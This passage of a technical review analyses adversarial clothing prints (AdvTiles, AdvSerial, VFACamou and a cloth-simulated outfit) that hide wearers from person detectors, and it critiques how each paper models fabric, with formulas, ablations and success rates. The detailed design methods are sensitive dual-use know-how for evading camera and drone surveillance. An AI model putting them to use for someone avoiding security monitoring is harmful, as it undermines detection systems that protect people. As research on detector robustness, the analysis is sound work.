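For one cell, $P$ holds each tile's share in a soft mixture, and $H$ is 1 for the winning tile and 0 for the rest. The function $\text{sg}$ leaves its contents unchanged but treats them as constant in the gradient calculation. In the rendered image the two $P$ terms cancel, so only the winning tile appears. Only the last $P$ contributes to the gradient, which is computed as if the cell held the mixture. The optimizer can therefore use images of finished tiles and still get a gradient that indicates whether another tile would lower the person score.

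The detection loss is again the score of the box that overlaps the figure best. Three further penalties keep the camouflage presentable: one for mismatched edges, one for jumps in colour where tiles meet, and one for using too few tiles:

$$L_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i u_i \log u_i}{\log N}$$

Here $u_i$ is the share of cells that use tile $i$, and $N$ is the number of tiles. The penalty is 0 if all 76 tiles appear equally often and 1 if a single tile fills the grid. If four tiles shared the grid equally, it would be 0.68.

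### Why tiles might survive a fold

Wang and colleagues argue that a print optimized as one piece depends on the whole pattern staying intact, so folds and crossed arms can spoil it. They expect each tile to keep its local effect when other parts of the print are bent or hidden, because each tile has its own settings.

This is plausible, but the training does not directly enforce it. AdvTexture's optimizer tested random crops, but AdvTiles always appears as a complete outfit, and no term in the loss measures whether a small group of tiles would work without the others. The moving camera comes closest to enforcing this, because each image shows only roughly half the outfit, so the front has to work without the back. That is a much coarser requirement than working with a crease down the middle of the chest.

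Wang and colleagues cite a benefit under folding as a reason for using tiles, but they did not compare tiled and untiled prints on folded cloth, so they did not measure that benefit.

### AdvTiles on screen and on camera

In digital tests against YOLOv5, AdvTiles succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage. Tiled AdvTexture came within a percentage point of AdvTiles, and AdvReal, a patch from the AdvSerial team, reached 97.2% when repeated over the whole outfit. These differences are within the spread of the results, so learning the tiles and their layout seems to add little evasion beyond what full coverage provides, although it does make the print look like camouflage.

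AdvTiles does even worse on precision, the share of the detector's "person" boxes that are correct. Its precision was 24.8%. If each image contains one person, 100 images produce 2.5 correct boxes and roughly 7.6 wrong ones, compared with about 3.1 correct and 1.8 wrong for tiled AdvTexture. Some of the wrong boxes may be boxes that fit the wearer badly, which could still set off an alarm. The AdvTiles estimate is rough because its precision varied by about 11 points.

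The size and number of tiles also affect the result. Wang and colleagues chose 76 tiles of 64 × 64 pixels, which scored about 93.8% in their test of tile sizes and 91.5% in their test of tile numbers. Both scores are several points below the 97.5% in the main comparison, so the score probably varies with the set-up by more than the stated spread of 0.3 points.

They then made real clothes from the print. AdvTiles evaded detection more than 90% of the time from most angles around the body, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is good evidence that a print trained without a cloth model can still work despite the small folds and misalignments of real clothes. But the results are broken down by viewing angle, not posture, so they are only weak evidence of how well the print works when the wearer crouches or swings their arms.

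### Roadside cameras and drones

In *AdvSerial* (July 2026), Huang, Ren and colleagues designed a print for cameras mounted above a road. They animated a mesh of a clothed person by linear blend skinning, which moves each point of the surface by a weighted average of the movements of nearby bones. The clothes therefore bend with the limbs but can't swing or slide over them. Training combined flat patches pasted onto photographs, single rendered poses and runs of eight consecutive frames. In those runs, a frame counts for more the longer the detector has already missed the wearer, so training favours prints that keep the wearer hidden. With cameras three metres up indoors and five metres up outdoors, the print hid the wearer from YOLOv5 in 392 of 525 images, or about 75%, at confidence and IoU thresholds of 0.5. The detector found a standing wearer in 9% of frames and a walking one in 36%.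 Huang and colleagues think that moving limbs hide parts of the print and expose more of the uncovered body, and they plan to include larger movements and cloth deformation in later training.

VFACamou, which Yan and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed to evade detection from drones. It uses the same kind of posable person as UV-Attack and also generates its pattern with a diffusion model, but it pulls the colours towards military greens, yellows and greys. Training minimises the largest overlap between the true box and any confident "person" box. Rendering the person at four different sizes during training raised the success rate against Faster R-CNN from 58.96% to 93.02%, at an IoU threshold of 0.1. In Yan and colleagues' own test with many poses, UV-Attack scored only 43.28%, about half of what Li and colleagues had reported at that threshold. The size of the people in the test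 images may explain the gap, since VFACamou also scored much lower when its training did not vary the size. The simulated camera looked down at only 2 to 18 degrees, which is shallow for a drone. The physical test was filmed from a real drone but had only one wearer.

### Whether the poses matter

UV-Attack and AdvTiles seem to support opposite conclusions about whether a print needs to be trained on many body poses. In UV-Attack, a print trained in one pose worked in about a quarter of the test images. The AdvTiles print was also trained in one pose, but it worked at most angles when a real person wore it.

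Pose may matter less when each small region of the print is effective on its own, because an arm that covers some regions leaves others in view. But repeating a pattern is not enough to make each region effective. Li and colleagues' fixed-pose print apparently also repeated its pattern over the body, yet it failed in new poses. Movement also weakened AdvTexture, whose regions are supposed to work separately. In Huang and colleagues' posture test, the detector found the person wearing it in 8% of frames when they stood still and 61% when they swung their arms.

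Test difficulty is probably a larger part of the explanation. Li and colleagues rendered people in a wide range of poses, some of them unnatural. The AdvTiles measurements mainly cover a wearer seen from different sides, and a print trained on an upright figure should do well on someone who stays upright. The detectors also differed.

Adding poses helped much less in AdvSerial's ablation than in UV-Attack's. Adding posed figures to the basic method raised the success rate against a small version of YOLOv5 from 82.75% to 84.25%. With the other two components already in place, the rate rose from 87.55% to 89.85%. Huang and colleagues averaged each rate over three training runs, and the gains are larger than the variation between runs. But the basic method could improve by only about 17 points, whereas Li and colleagues' fixed-pose print could improve by about 75.

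Training on one fixed pose seems good enough for a wearer who stands and turns, but the rendered tests suggest that varied poses work better for someone who moves freely. Nobody has tested UV-Attack and AdvTiles on the same people. A fair comparison would need four outfits of the same cut, two with learned tiles and two without. In each pair, one outfit would be trained on a fixed pose and the other on many. The same wearers would then walk, crouch and swing their arms in front of the same detector. If the tiled outfit trained on one pose did as well as the one trained on many, designers could train without a posable model of a person.

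## Simulated garments, 2025: training on whole walking sequences

The clothes in UV-Attack and AdvSerial bend with the limbs, but they can't swing, bunch up or lag behind. In November 2025, Zhou and colleagues published an outfit designed using HOOD, a learned cloth simulator that models these movements. They dressed a digital walker in a shirt and trousers and optimized the print on all the frames of a walk together. When they filmed people in the printed outfit, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames, but the wearer stayed undetected throughout only about 40% of the clips.

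### A shirt, trousers and a hat

The print starts from shop photographs of a Southeast Asian-style shirt, trousers and hat. An existing network transfers each photograph to the flat texture of a 3D garment. The software then reduces the texture to six colours and converts each colour to printer inks and back, so that the resulting colours are printable. Each colour gets 600 control points, placed where it occurs in the original design. After that, the print works like AdvCaT's camouflage.

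The walk comes from nine key poses of a man of standard size. The software fills in 12 frames between each pose and the next, and between the last and the first, and one extra frame brings the cycle to 109. The supplement describes the walk this way, but the main text describes 12 interpolated key poses followed by four still frames. The man walks at about one metre per second, and a virtual camera four metres away views him from 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. The camera can be on any side of him but does not move during a walk.

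The hat is a rigid dome. The shirt and trousers get new fabric properties in each training run. The heaviest cloth weighs about 16 times as much as the lightest, and the stiffest resists bending about 20,000 times as strongly as the most flexible.

Zhou and colleagues also pin the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to the body, because simulated clothes tend to drift over a long walk. Real shirts ride up and twist at the shoulders, so pinning removes some of the misplacement that a print has to tolerate, and training on a single body removes more.

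The paper describes the optimization as working back through both the simulator and the renderer. But a print's colours don't affect how the cloth moves, so the gradient with respect to the print only needs to pass through the renderer.

### How HOOD moves a garment

Conventional cloth simulators calculate the forces in the fabric at every moment, which is slow. Grigorev, Thomaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *HOOD*, trained a neural network to predict the resulting motion directly. The network takes the garment's current shape and velocity and predicts an acceleration for each vertex, meaning each corner of the mesh's triangles. From the acceleration $a$, the software updates the vertex's velocity $u$ and then its position $x$:

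$$u^{t+1} = u^t + a\,\Delta t, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + u^{t+1}\Delta t$$

Suppose a point on the hem is moving forward at 1 metre per second, the time step $\Delta t$ is a thirtieth of a second, and the predicted acceleration is −6 metres per second squared. The speed drops to 0.8 metres per second and the point moves forward by 2.7 cm. The new shape becomes the input for the next step.

The network predicts the accelerations from a graph of the garment. Each vertex stores its velocity, its mass and the direction the cloth faces there. Each edge between neighbouring vertices stores their relative position now and in the unstretched garment, which together show how far the cloth has stretched. The stiffness and density of the fabric are also inputs. Extra edges link the garment to the nearest points on the body wherever the two are close enough to touch.

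The network then passes messages along the edges:

$$e_{ij} \leftarrow f_e(e_{ij}, v_i, v_j), \qquad v_i \leftarrow f_v\Big(v_i,\; \sum_j e_{ij}^{\text{body}},\; \sum_j e_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ holds the numbers for vertex $i$, $e_{ij}$ holds those for the edge between vertices $i$ and $j$, and $f_e$ and $f_v$ are small neural networks. In each round, $f_e$ first updates each edge's numbers from those of the two vertices it joins. Then $f_v$ updates each vertex's numbers from those of all the edges that meet there. After 15 rounds, another small network converts each vertex's numbers into an acceleration.

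Each round passes information only to neighboring vertices, so 15 rounds on a fine mesh carry a tug 15 edges per time step. Real fabric hardly stretches, so a tug at the waist reaches the hem almost at once, and the slower simulated cloth looks like rubber. Grigorev and colleagues therefore add two coarser graphs that connect a subset of the same vertices with longer edges. With these, 15 rounds reach as far as 48 edges of the fine mesh. A network with 48 rounds on the fine mesh alone was slightly more accurate by the training measure, but it ran at 5 frames per second instead of 13.6.

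Because the rules are local, the network also works on garments outside its training set. That set did include a shirt and trousers, the two garments in Zhou and colleagues' outfit.

### Learning from energies instead of examples

Grigorev and colleagues trained the network without any recordings or simulations of moving cloth. They scored each predicted shape by its energy, using six terms:

$$L = L_{\text{stretching}} + L_{\text{bending}} + L_{\text{gravity}} + L_{\text{friction}} + L_{\text{collision}} + L_{\text{inertia}}$$

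The stretching term grows when triangles change size or shape, and the bending term grows when neighbouring triangles meet at a different angle than they would at rest. The gravity term shrinks as the cloth moves lower. The friction term grows when the cloth slides over the skin, and the collision term rises steeply when the cloth gets too close to the body or sinks into it.

The inertia term makes the cloth keep moving. Its usual form for a vertex of mass $m$ is

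$$L_{\text{inertia}} = \frac{m}{2\,\Delta t^2}\,\big\lVert x^{t+1} - 2x^t + x^{t-1}\big\rVert^2$$

With no force on it, a point that moved from 0 cm to 3 cm in one step would reach 6 cm in the next, where the inertia term is zero. If the stretched fabric pulls it back, it stops short of 6 cm, where the inertia and stretching terms balance. The gradient of the inertia term is mass times acceleration, and the gradients of the other terms are the forces with their signs reversed. These gradients cancel at the lowest total energy, so mass times acceleration equals the total force, which is Newton's second law. The network learns to get close to this minimum in one pass.

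The network was trained on 52 recorded motion sequences, with bodies of random shape. In training it predicted at most five steps ahead, which was enough for it to run for hundreds of steps afterwards.

HOOD has no term for cloth touching cloth, so a garment can pass through itself. During a walk, this could happen where the trouser legs brush together or a sleeve presses against the side of the shirt. The simulation may therefore get some of the deepest folds wrong, and those folds hide the most print. Grigorev and colleagues judged realism by showing pairs of animations to 30 viewers, not by measuring real fabric.

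### A loss that favours the worst frames

For each frame, Zhou and colleagues use the same loss as AdvCaT, the confidence of the box that best overlaps the wearer. They combine the frames of a walk into a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,L(x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\gamma L(x_t)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{\gamma L(x_k)}}$$

Here $x_t$ is frame $t$, $T$ is the number of frames and $\gamma$ is 2. The weights are a softmax of the detection scores, so frames in which the detector is more confident count for more. With scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, a three-frame walk works out as follows:

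| Detection score | $e^{2 \times \text{score}}$ | Weight | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.200 | 0.060 |
| 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.665 | 0.599 |

The loss is 0.672, compared with a plain average of 0.433. The worst frame has two thirds of the weight instead of one third.

With $\gamma = 2$, the preference for high-scoring frames is fairly mild. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no frame can have more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the weight of another. If one frame out of 109 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, that frame would get 6% of the weight, compared with 0.9% in a plain average. A much larger $\gamma$ would put almost all the weight on the highest-scoring frame.

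The software treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, in this example, the optimizer could lower the loss by raising the score of the 0.1 frame, which would take weight away from the 0.9 frame but make the detector more confident about the wearer.

This loss does not depend on the order of the frames, so unlike AdvSerial's, it gives no extra reward for keeping the wearer hidden for a long unbroken stretch.

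### Three measures for a clip

An average over frames can hide a brief but clear detection, so Zhou and colleagues report three measures. All three use an IoU threshold of 0.1, and the two that count detections, SeqASR and NDR, also use a confidence threshold of 0.3. These thresholds are stricter on the clothes than those in most earlier tests.

- The sequence-level attack success rate (SeqASR) is the share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, calculated for each clip and then averaged over the clips.
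- The conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the detector's mean confidence in the worst tenth of each clip's frames, again averaged over the clips. Lower is better for the wearer.
- The non-detection rate (NDR) is the share of clips in which the detector never finds the wearer.

For example, a detector might draw no boxes in one ten-frame clip. In a second clip of the same length, it might draw none in eight frames but find the wearer in the other two, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.9. The SeqASR would be the average of 100% and 80%, which is 90%. The worst tenth of each clip is a single frame, so the CVaR would be the average of 0 and 0.9, or 45 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The NDR would be 50%.

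The written definition of NDR is slightly stricter than this description. It requires both the highest confidence and the highest IoU in a clip to stay below their thresholds, whereas a frame counts towards SeqASR if either is low enough. A box with low confidence but high IoU would therefore disqualify a clip under NDR, while its frame would still count as an evasion under SeqASR.

### Results on screen and on camera

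Zhou and colleagues printed the patterns on polyester, sewed the shirt and trousers, and pressed the hat's pattern onto a blank white hat. They filmed the outfit indoors and outdoors from cameras 2.5 to 3 metres up, starting with the wearer three metres away.

| Measure | Rendered clips | Filmed clips |
|---|---|---|
| SeqASR | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| CVaR | 22.0 | 51.6 |
| NDR | 73.6% | 39.6% |

The main text mentions 200 filmed clips, but the supplement lists 192, divided among four versions of the outfit. That leaves 48 for the full version, which fits the 39.6% result (19 of 48 clips). The 2,160 rendered clips likewise seems to be a total for all five methods in the paper's comparison, at 432 each. With 48 clips, the filmed NDR has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and probably more, because clips of the same outfit resemble each other.

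The SeqASR fell by less than 9 points on camera, but the NDR fell by nearly half, because a single frame with a detection makes a clip fail the NDR test. Each clip lasts about three seconds and has about 180 frames. At a SeqASR of 86.2%, the detector finds the wearer in roughly 25 of those frames on average, or for 0.4 seconds. If all the detections fall in the 29 clips that failed the NDR test, the average for those clips is about 0.7 seconds. An alarm triggered by a single detection would catch the wearer in most clips, but one that requires a full second of unbroken detection often would not.

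### The same walk, simulated again

The rendered clips use new background photographs but otherwise keep the training set-up, including HOOD. They also seem to use the same walk, since each has 218 frames, exactly twice the 109-frame training cycle. For a longer test, Zhou and colleagues plotted the detector's confidence over 327 frames, and it stayed near zero throughout. But 327 is three times 109, so the longer clip probably repeats the same walk three times. It therefore adds little evidence about long or varied movement.

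The 94.7% was therefore measured on the same kinds of movement, cloth and body as in training, so it could be high even if HOOD's simulated folds looked nothing like real ones.

The fabric test has a similar limit, because its three fixed sets of fabric properties came from the 10%, 50% and 90% points of the range used in training. Zhou and colleagues rendered T-shirts with each set, and the SeqASR was 91.0% for stiff, heavy denim, 90.1% for cotton and 92.2% for light chiffon. The filmed clothes were all polyester.

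The paper attributes this stability to the cloth simulation and the sequence training, and reports that earlier prints degraded substantially when the fabric changed. Its figures don't support that comparison. The four earlier prints scored much lower overall, but none varied by more than about four points between denim, cotton and chiffon. Prints optimized without HOOD were thus almost as stable across fabrics as the new one. Either fabric matters little to these prints or the simulated fabrics look too similar to reveal a weakness.

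Motion blur is another difference between rendered and filmed cloth. Zhou and colleagues varied the strength, colour and direction of the light during training, but they do not list blur among the changes. Their camera recorded 60 frames per second, so its shutter could stay open for at most a sixtieth of a second. In that time, cloth moving at one metre per second travels 1.7 cm. At 25 frames per second, the rate of the surveillance camera in the AdvSerial tests, it could travel 4 cm, enough to smear the smaller patches of a print. A swinging forearm moves faster than that. Hou and colleagues address fabric and motion blur together in *FAB-Attack*, presented at ACM Multimedia in 2025.

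### Taking the method apart

The filmed ablations are the best evidence for the method because they test real cloth instead of simulated cloth. Zhou and colleagues made three more outfits, each designed without one component of the method, and filmed 48 clips of each.

| Version | SeqASR, rendered | SeqASR, filmed | CVaR, filmed | Clips with no detection, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% | 86.2% | 51.6 | 19 of 48 (39.6%) |
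| Without the hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 73.5 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| Without the sequence loss | 86.1% | 71.3% | 77.0 | 2 of 48 (4.2%) |
| Without HOOD | 58.3% | 56.6% | 84.5 | 1 of 48 (2.1%) |

The effect of the sequence loss is the easiest to interpret. Removing the loss left the wearer undetected in more frames than removing the hat did, but fewer clips were entirely free of detections. This pattern would be expected if the loss mainly improves evasion in the worst frames. The difference between 19 detection-free clips and 2 is far too large to be explained by the small number of clips, but it could partly reflect luck in a single optimization run, since the paper reports no repeated runs.

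Removing HOOD caused the largest drop, nearly 30 points of SeqASR on camera. Zhou and colleagues write that this shows the need to model realistic drape, bending and contact with the body. But their explanation depends on what moved the clothes in the version without HOOD, which they do not report.

If the garments kept one fixed shape, the print was optimized without any bent knees or swinging arms. The loss of 30 points would then mostly repeat Li and colleagues' finding with UV-Attack that a print trained in one pose does badly in others. If the garments followed the limbs by linear blend skinning, as in AdvSerial, the loss would be strong evidence for simulating cloth. In both cases, removing HOOD also removes the random fabrics, because stiffness and density affect the image only through the simulator. A skinned garment with the same walk, the same cameras and some random warping would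 be a fairer comparison.

Some indirect evidence suggests that HOOD's cloth is a reasonable stand-in for real cloth. The print made without HOOD scored almost the same on HOOD's cloth (58.3%) as on real cloth (56.6%), while the other three prints lost 8 to 15 points on camera. That print was trained on neither HOOD's folds nor real ones, so its rendered score was not inflated by training on the same simulator. The match could still be a coincidence, because errors in the cloth and errors in the lighting or printing can cancel out.

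The hat contributes 24.5 points on camera, almost as much as HOOD, and involves no cloth model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the head is one of the detector's main cues for a person. The camera angle probably adds to the effect, since a hat takes up much more of the picture when seen from above. The paper describes this ablation in one place as a test of the hat's texture and in another as removing the hat, so it is unclear whether the wearer was bare-headed or wore an ordinary hat. An unpatterned hat would also cover the head and might provide part of the benefit.

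### No clips of ordinary clothes

Zhou and colleagues report no clips of people in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how often YOLOv3 would have missed the wearers anyway. Wu and colleagues included photographs of ordinary clothes in 2019, and Hu and colleagues filmed random camouflage beside AdvCaT.

From a moderate height, the omission might not matter. Huang and colleagues filmed people in ordinary clothes from cameras three and five metres up, and the detector found them in every frame, whether they stood, turned, walked, ran or crept. But those outdoor cameras looked down at no more than about 45 degrees, while Zhou and colleagues list an angle of 65 degrees, plus or minus 10, for their filmed clips. Detectors are trained mostly on photographs taken near eye level and can miss people seen from above. In Huang and colleagues' simulation at 60 degrees, plainly dressed figures went undetected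 in 5.6% of images on a sunny day and 30.6% on a clear night. In Zhou and colleagues' own rendered tests, every rival print also evaded detection more often as the camera was raised, as one would expect if the detector already had trouble with steep views.

The ablations give a rough lower bound on the full outfit's effect. The print made without HOOD was filmed in the same way and scored 56.6%. Unless that print made its wearer easier to detect, ordinary clothes would have scored no higher, so the full outfit accounts for somewhere between 30 and all 86 of the points it scored. Filming the same people from the same positions in unpatterned polyester and a plain hat would narrow this range.

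## How closely the warp models match real fabric

Real fabric stretches slightly, wrinkles, folds over itself and keeps swinging after the body stops. Designers have imitated this with five main kinds of model. Xu and colleagues bent a flat picture in the image plane with a thin-plate spline (TPS). For AdvCaT, Hu and colleagues used one spline to slide the print over the surface of the clothes and another to bend the whole figure. In UV-Attack and AdvSerial, the clothes move with the joints of the body. Zhou and colleagues simulated the cloth itself.

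| Model | Stretching | Fine wrinkles | A fold that hides cloth | Shading | Contact with the body | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPS in the image | Yes, without limit | Only if wider than the gaps between control points | No | No | No | Only as separate recorded frames |
| TPS on the texture | Yes, without limit | No | No | Of the unchanged figure | No | No |
| 3D TPS | Yes, without limit | No | No | Of the bent figure | No | No |
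| Surface driven by the body | Mostly near joints | No | No, but limbs hide cloth | Of the limbs and trunk | Cloth sticks to the body | Follows the pose with no lag |
| Cloth simulation | Yes, with resistance | Down to the size of the mesh triangles | Yes, but layers can pass through each other | Yes, but shadows are usually missing | Yes | Yes |

Warping an image moves its colours without darkening them. Xu and colleagues varied the brightness of whole frames, so the bottom of a fold was lit like the top. AdvCaT and the simulated outfit both use the PyTorch3D renderer, whose standard shading darkens a surface according to its angle to the light but casts no shadows. A deep fold in a real shirt is dark largely because the surrounding cloth blocks the light, so even the simulated folds are probably too bright.

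### A plate is stiff where cloth is soft

The bending energy that a thin-plate spline minimizes contains only second derivatives. These are all zero when a print is stretched evenly to twice its width, so the stretch adds no energy, while a sharp wrinkle adds a lot. Woven fabric, by contrast, barely stretches but bends under its own weight. Most T-shirts are knitted and stretch more, but they still wrinkle far more easily than they stretch.

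The spline can also make part of a flat print look longer, which cannot happen with unstretchable cloth at a fixed distance from the camera. Tilting the cloth away from the camera only makes it look shorter.

The control points are the spline's only information about the cloth. Between them it takes the smoothest route, whatever the fabric did there.

### A wrinkle narrower than a square

Suppose the corners of the checkerboard are 2.5 cm apart, and a narrow wrinkle runs down the middle of every column of squares. Each wrinkle takes up 1 cm of cloth, which rises and falls at 60 degrees. Seen from straight ahead, a 60-degree slope looks half its real length, so the wrinkle looks 0.5 cm wide and the corners on either side of it appear 2 cm apart.

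Every corner has moved as if the shirt were squeezed to 80% of its width. The spline can reproduce this exactly with its affine part alone, where $a_1 = -0.2$ and all the bending weights $c_i$ are zero. The result is a slightly narrower print with no wrinkles.

| Distance along the cloth from a corner | 0 | 0.75 cm | 1.75 cm | 2.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real position in the picture | 0 | 0.75 cm | 1.25 cm | 2 cm |
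| Position according to the spline | 0 | 0.60 cm | 1.40 cm | 2 cm |

The two middle columns are the edges of the wrinkle, and the spline misplaces each by 0.15 cm. Only a finer grid would reveal this mistake. Fitting the spline to half the corners and predicting the other half would not, because every corner's position exactly matches the squeezed print.

Whether a 0.15 cm error matters depends on the camera. Xu and colleagues shrank their frames to 416 × 416 pixels. If a wearer 170 cm tall is 300 pixels tall in the frame, each pixel covers about 0.57 cm, and the error is about a quarter of a pixel. At that distance, the missing shading probably matters more than the misplaced colours.

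### A fold that hides 2 cm

A fold causes a different kind of error. For example, a 10 cm strip of cloth might have a checkerboard corner every 2.5 cm. If the piece from 4 to 6 cm tucks in behind the rest, only 8 cm remain in view, and the cloth at 4 cm appears right beside the cloth at 6 cm in the picture. The checkerboard detector cannot find the corner at 5 cm because it is inside the fold.

The spline has to work from the other four corners. If the fold runs straight down the shirt and every row of corners moves alike, the warp comes close to a cubic spline, the one-dimensional curve with the least bending. This gives:

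| Mark on the cloth | 1 cm | 2.5 cm | 4 cm | 5 cm | 6 cm | 7.5 cm | 9 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real position in the picture | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 | hidden | 4.00 | 5.50 | 7.00 |
| Position according to the spline | 1.08 | 2.50 | 3.48 | 4.00 | 4.52 | 5.50 | 6.92 |

The 2 cm of cloth that should be hidden in the fold still take up about 1 cm of the picture. The first centimetre of flat cloth beside the fold also appears 8% too long, which would not happen with unstretched fabric.

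More corners would narrow the smear but not remove it, because a smooth function cannot reproduce the jump in the real picture, where one pixel shows the cloth at 4 cm and the next shows it at 6 cm. Even if the warp doubled back on itself, the software would need depth information to determine which layer was in front, and a flat warp has none.

This error is also small in pixels, with a smear less than two pixels wide at the distance above. But several folds together could hide enough of the print to make the attack fail. *3D Invisible Cloak* reports a test in which black stickers of different sizes were stuck on a printed 29 × 43 cm patch. The wearer still evaded YOLOv2 with 20% of the patch covered, but not with 22% or more. A fold that hides a 2 cm strip from top to bottom removes 7% of such a patch, so three would reach that limit. The limit is approximate because the paper illustrates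 it with examples instead of success rates. A sticker also leaves the rest of the print in place, whereas a fold pushes the remaining parts together.

### The crease formula in DAP

In the crease transformation of Guesmi and colleagues, each crease has a random point and a vector $v$, and every pixel moves by

$$\text{shift} = v\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{w^2 + h^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the pixel's distance from the line through that point in the direction of $v$, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the patch. The paper writes $d^2$ as $\sin^2\theta$ times the squared distance from the chosen point, which comes to the same thing.

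The crease formula printed by Guesmi and colleagues moves every pixel parallel to the crease line, so each pixel keeps its distance from the line. This is a shear, like sliding the cards in a pack sideways over one another, and it preserves area. The formula as printed therefore does not compress the pixels, although Guesmi and colleagues describe it as doing so, and it does not hide any of them. In a real crease, cloth moves towards the line from both sides, and some of it disappears from view.

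It also bends the print very little. On a 20 cm square patch, a 1 cm shift along the middle would bow a straight stripe across it by just over a millimetre. Combining several creases adds limited variety because their directions are all within 5 degrees of each other.

Simulated deformation weakened the DAP patch more than an older natural-looking patch. It raised YOLOv7's average precision by 19 points on the DAP patch, from 17.7% to 36.7%, and by 12 points on the older one. However, the older patch was much less effective to begin with, since the detector's precision on it was already 60.8%. The test also mixed creases with rigid changes such as rotation. Guesmi and colleagues' ablations remove parts of the loss but not the crease transformation, so they do not show how much it contributed.

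### Wrinkles laid over a patch

During training, *3D Invisible Cloak* overlays the patch with pictures of wrinkles and with patterns for the curvature of the body, which the paper calls "radian". It also tilts the patch and covers random regions. The paper gives no formula for the overlays, but an ordinary overlay would add the shading that a spline lacks and would not shift the print the way a spline does.

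The team printed one cloak with each addition and photographed people in them three metres from the camera, turned by 15 degrees. These are the averages of the indoor and outdoor success rates against YOLOv2:

| Added to the usual changes of size, rotation, light and noise | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| Curvature | 92.5% |
| Wrinkles | 94% |
| Covered regions | 96% |
| Tilt | 97% |
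| All four | 97.5% |

Each of the four additions helped. The two that imitate the shape of cloth helped least, but the differences among the four are small enough to be due to chance. The results suggest that tilting and covering a flat patch helped about as much as imitating fabric.

When the researchers deliberately wrinkled the cloak trained on wrinkles, it succeeded 80% of the time. They give no figure for the plain cloak wrinkled in the same way, so the overlay's benefit on wrinkled cloth is unknown.

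The paper's 77% success rate for moving wearers is even weaker evidence about the overlays, because it comes from a cloak trained with none of the four additions. The only other cloak the team filmed, designed to stop the detector from reporting any object at all, also lacked them. A 2025 journal version of *3D Invisible Cloak* repeats the 77% figure and adds a success rate of 83.95% for moving wearers against YOLOv5.

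### Warps in virtual try-on

Virtual try-on software takes a shop's photograph of a garment and puts the garment on a photograph of a customer. Its developers also have to predict where each part of the fabric will appear on a body. They can check their predictions against real photographs, because many shops publish a picture of someone wearing the garment.

Early virtual try-on systems relied on the thin-plate spline. *VITON* (2017) fits the spline by matching the garment's outline to the region it should cover on the person, because accurate annotations of clothing were not available. It accepts the small displacements that imperfect warping leaves. In *Toward Characteristic-Preserving Image-based Virtual Try-On Network*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to set the spline's parameters. They trained it on 14,221 pairs of photographs, using the difference in colour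 between the warped garment and the worn one as the loss.

CP-VTON, the system by Wang and colleagues, has only 25 control points, in a 5 × 5 grid. Its images measure 256 × 192 pixels, so if the grid spans the image, neighbouring points are 48 pixels apart across and 64 apart down. Wang and colleagues write that the warped garment cannot align perfectly with the body. A second network therefore generates its own image of the person, and a mask sets how much of the warped garment to keep at each pixel. A printed shirt cannot be corrected this way, so any misalignment during an adversarial print's training stays in the finished pattern.

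*ClothFlow* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) replaced the spline with a dense flow, which estimates a separate movement for each pixel. A dense flow can handle the fold in the example above, because one pixel can take its colour from the cloth at 4 cm and the next from the cloth at 6 cm. But it can also tear a print where the real fabric is intact. According to *Progressive Limb-Aware Virtual Try-On* (2025), a spline distorts clothes under large deformations because each of its parameters controls a coarse block of pixels, while ClothFlow's greater freedom makes pixels move unstably and textures bleed. *Shape-Guided Clothing Warping for Virtual Try-On* (2025) criticises both methods because they can leave clothes that do not fit the shape of the body.

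This is good evidence that a spline with a few control points is too coarse for clothes. It applies less strongly to the 2020 T-shirt, because Xu and colleagues measured up to 128 points directly and warped one picture of a worn shirt to match another of the same shirt. CP-VTON estimates only 25 points and warps a garment laid out for a shop photograph to fit a body, which is a much larger change.

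Try-on research offers few error figures that would apply to adversarial prints, which depend on where each part of the pattern sits within the garment's outline. *CP VTON+*, a later version of CP-VTON, puts people's own clothes back on them and compares the result with the original photograph. It scores the warp by intersection over union and the finished picture by two measures of visual similarity. Intersection over union measures only how well the warp fills the right area, so a striped shirt could score perfectly with every stripe 3 cm too low. Colour differences have a similar weakness, because a plain shirt looks the same however far its fabric has slipped.

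According to the survey *Image-Based Virtual Try-On* (2023), the underlying problem is a lack of true target positions for the spline's control points. A checkerboard shirt provides these positions. Xu and colleagues had them for every frame, but they used them to fit the warps and did not report testing the warps' accuracy.

### Comparing a model with filmed cloth

None of the papers on the garments described here reports the distance between its modelled cloth and filmed cloth, in centimetres or pixels. Xu and colleagues come closest, with a figure that lets readers compare a real deformation with the fitted spline by eye. Hu and colleagues did not fit AdvCaT's warps to any footage, so there is no particular frame to compare them with. For UV-Attack, the nearest evidence is the image-quality scores of the person model it uses. Those scores compare rendered colours with photographs of a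 performer, and colours can differ because of the lighting as well as the cloth.

Zhou and colleagues filmed their outfit to test whether the detector found the wearer, but did not use the footage to check the simulated folds against real ones. Viewers judged HOOD's realism in its evaluation. Its training on energies only pushes the simulated cloth to follow the equations in the loss, which may not accurately describe a particular polyester shirt.

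Researchers could test how closely the simulated fabric matches real fabric by capturing a real garment in 3D. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work that used a 3D scanner to record real clothing and estimate the body underneath. Researchers could also print a fine grid of distinguishable marks on the outfit and film it from several sides. Two cameras that see the same mark can locate it in space, which a single phone camera cannot do. The researchers would then run the simulator with the recorded body movement and measure the distance between each real mark and its simulated counterpart.

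Even an excellent simulator would not match every mark, because the same person can put on the same shirt twice and get different wrinkles. Small differences in how the cloth settles grow as it moves. EOT averages over many random deformations, so the model only has to produce each kind of wrinkle about as often as real cloth does.

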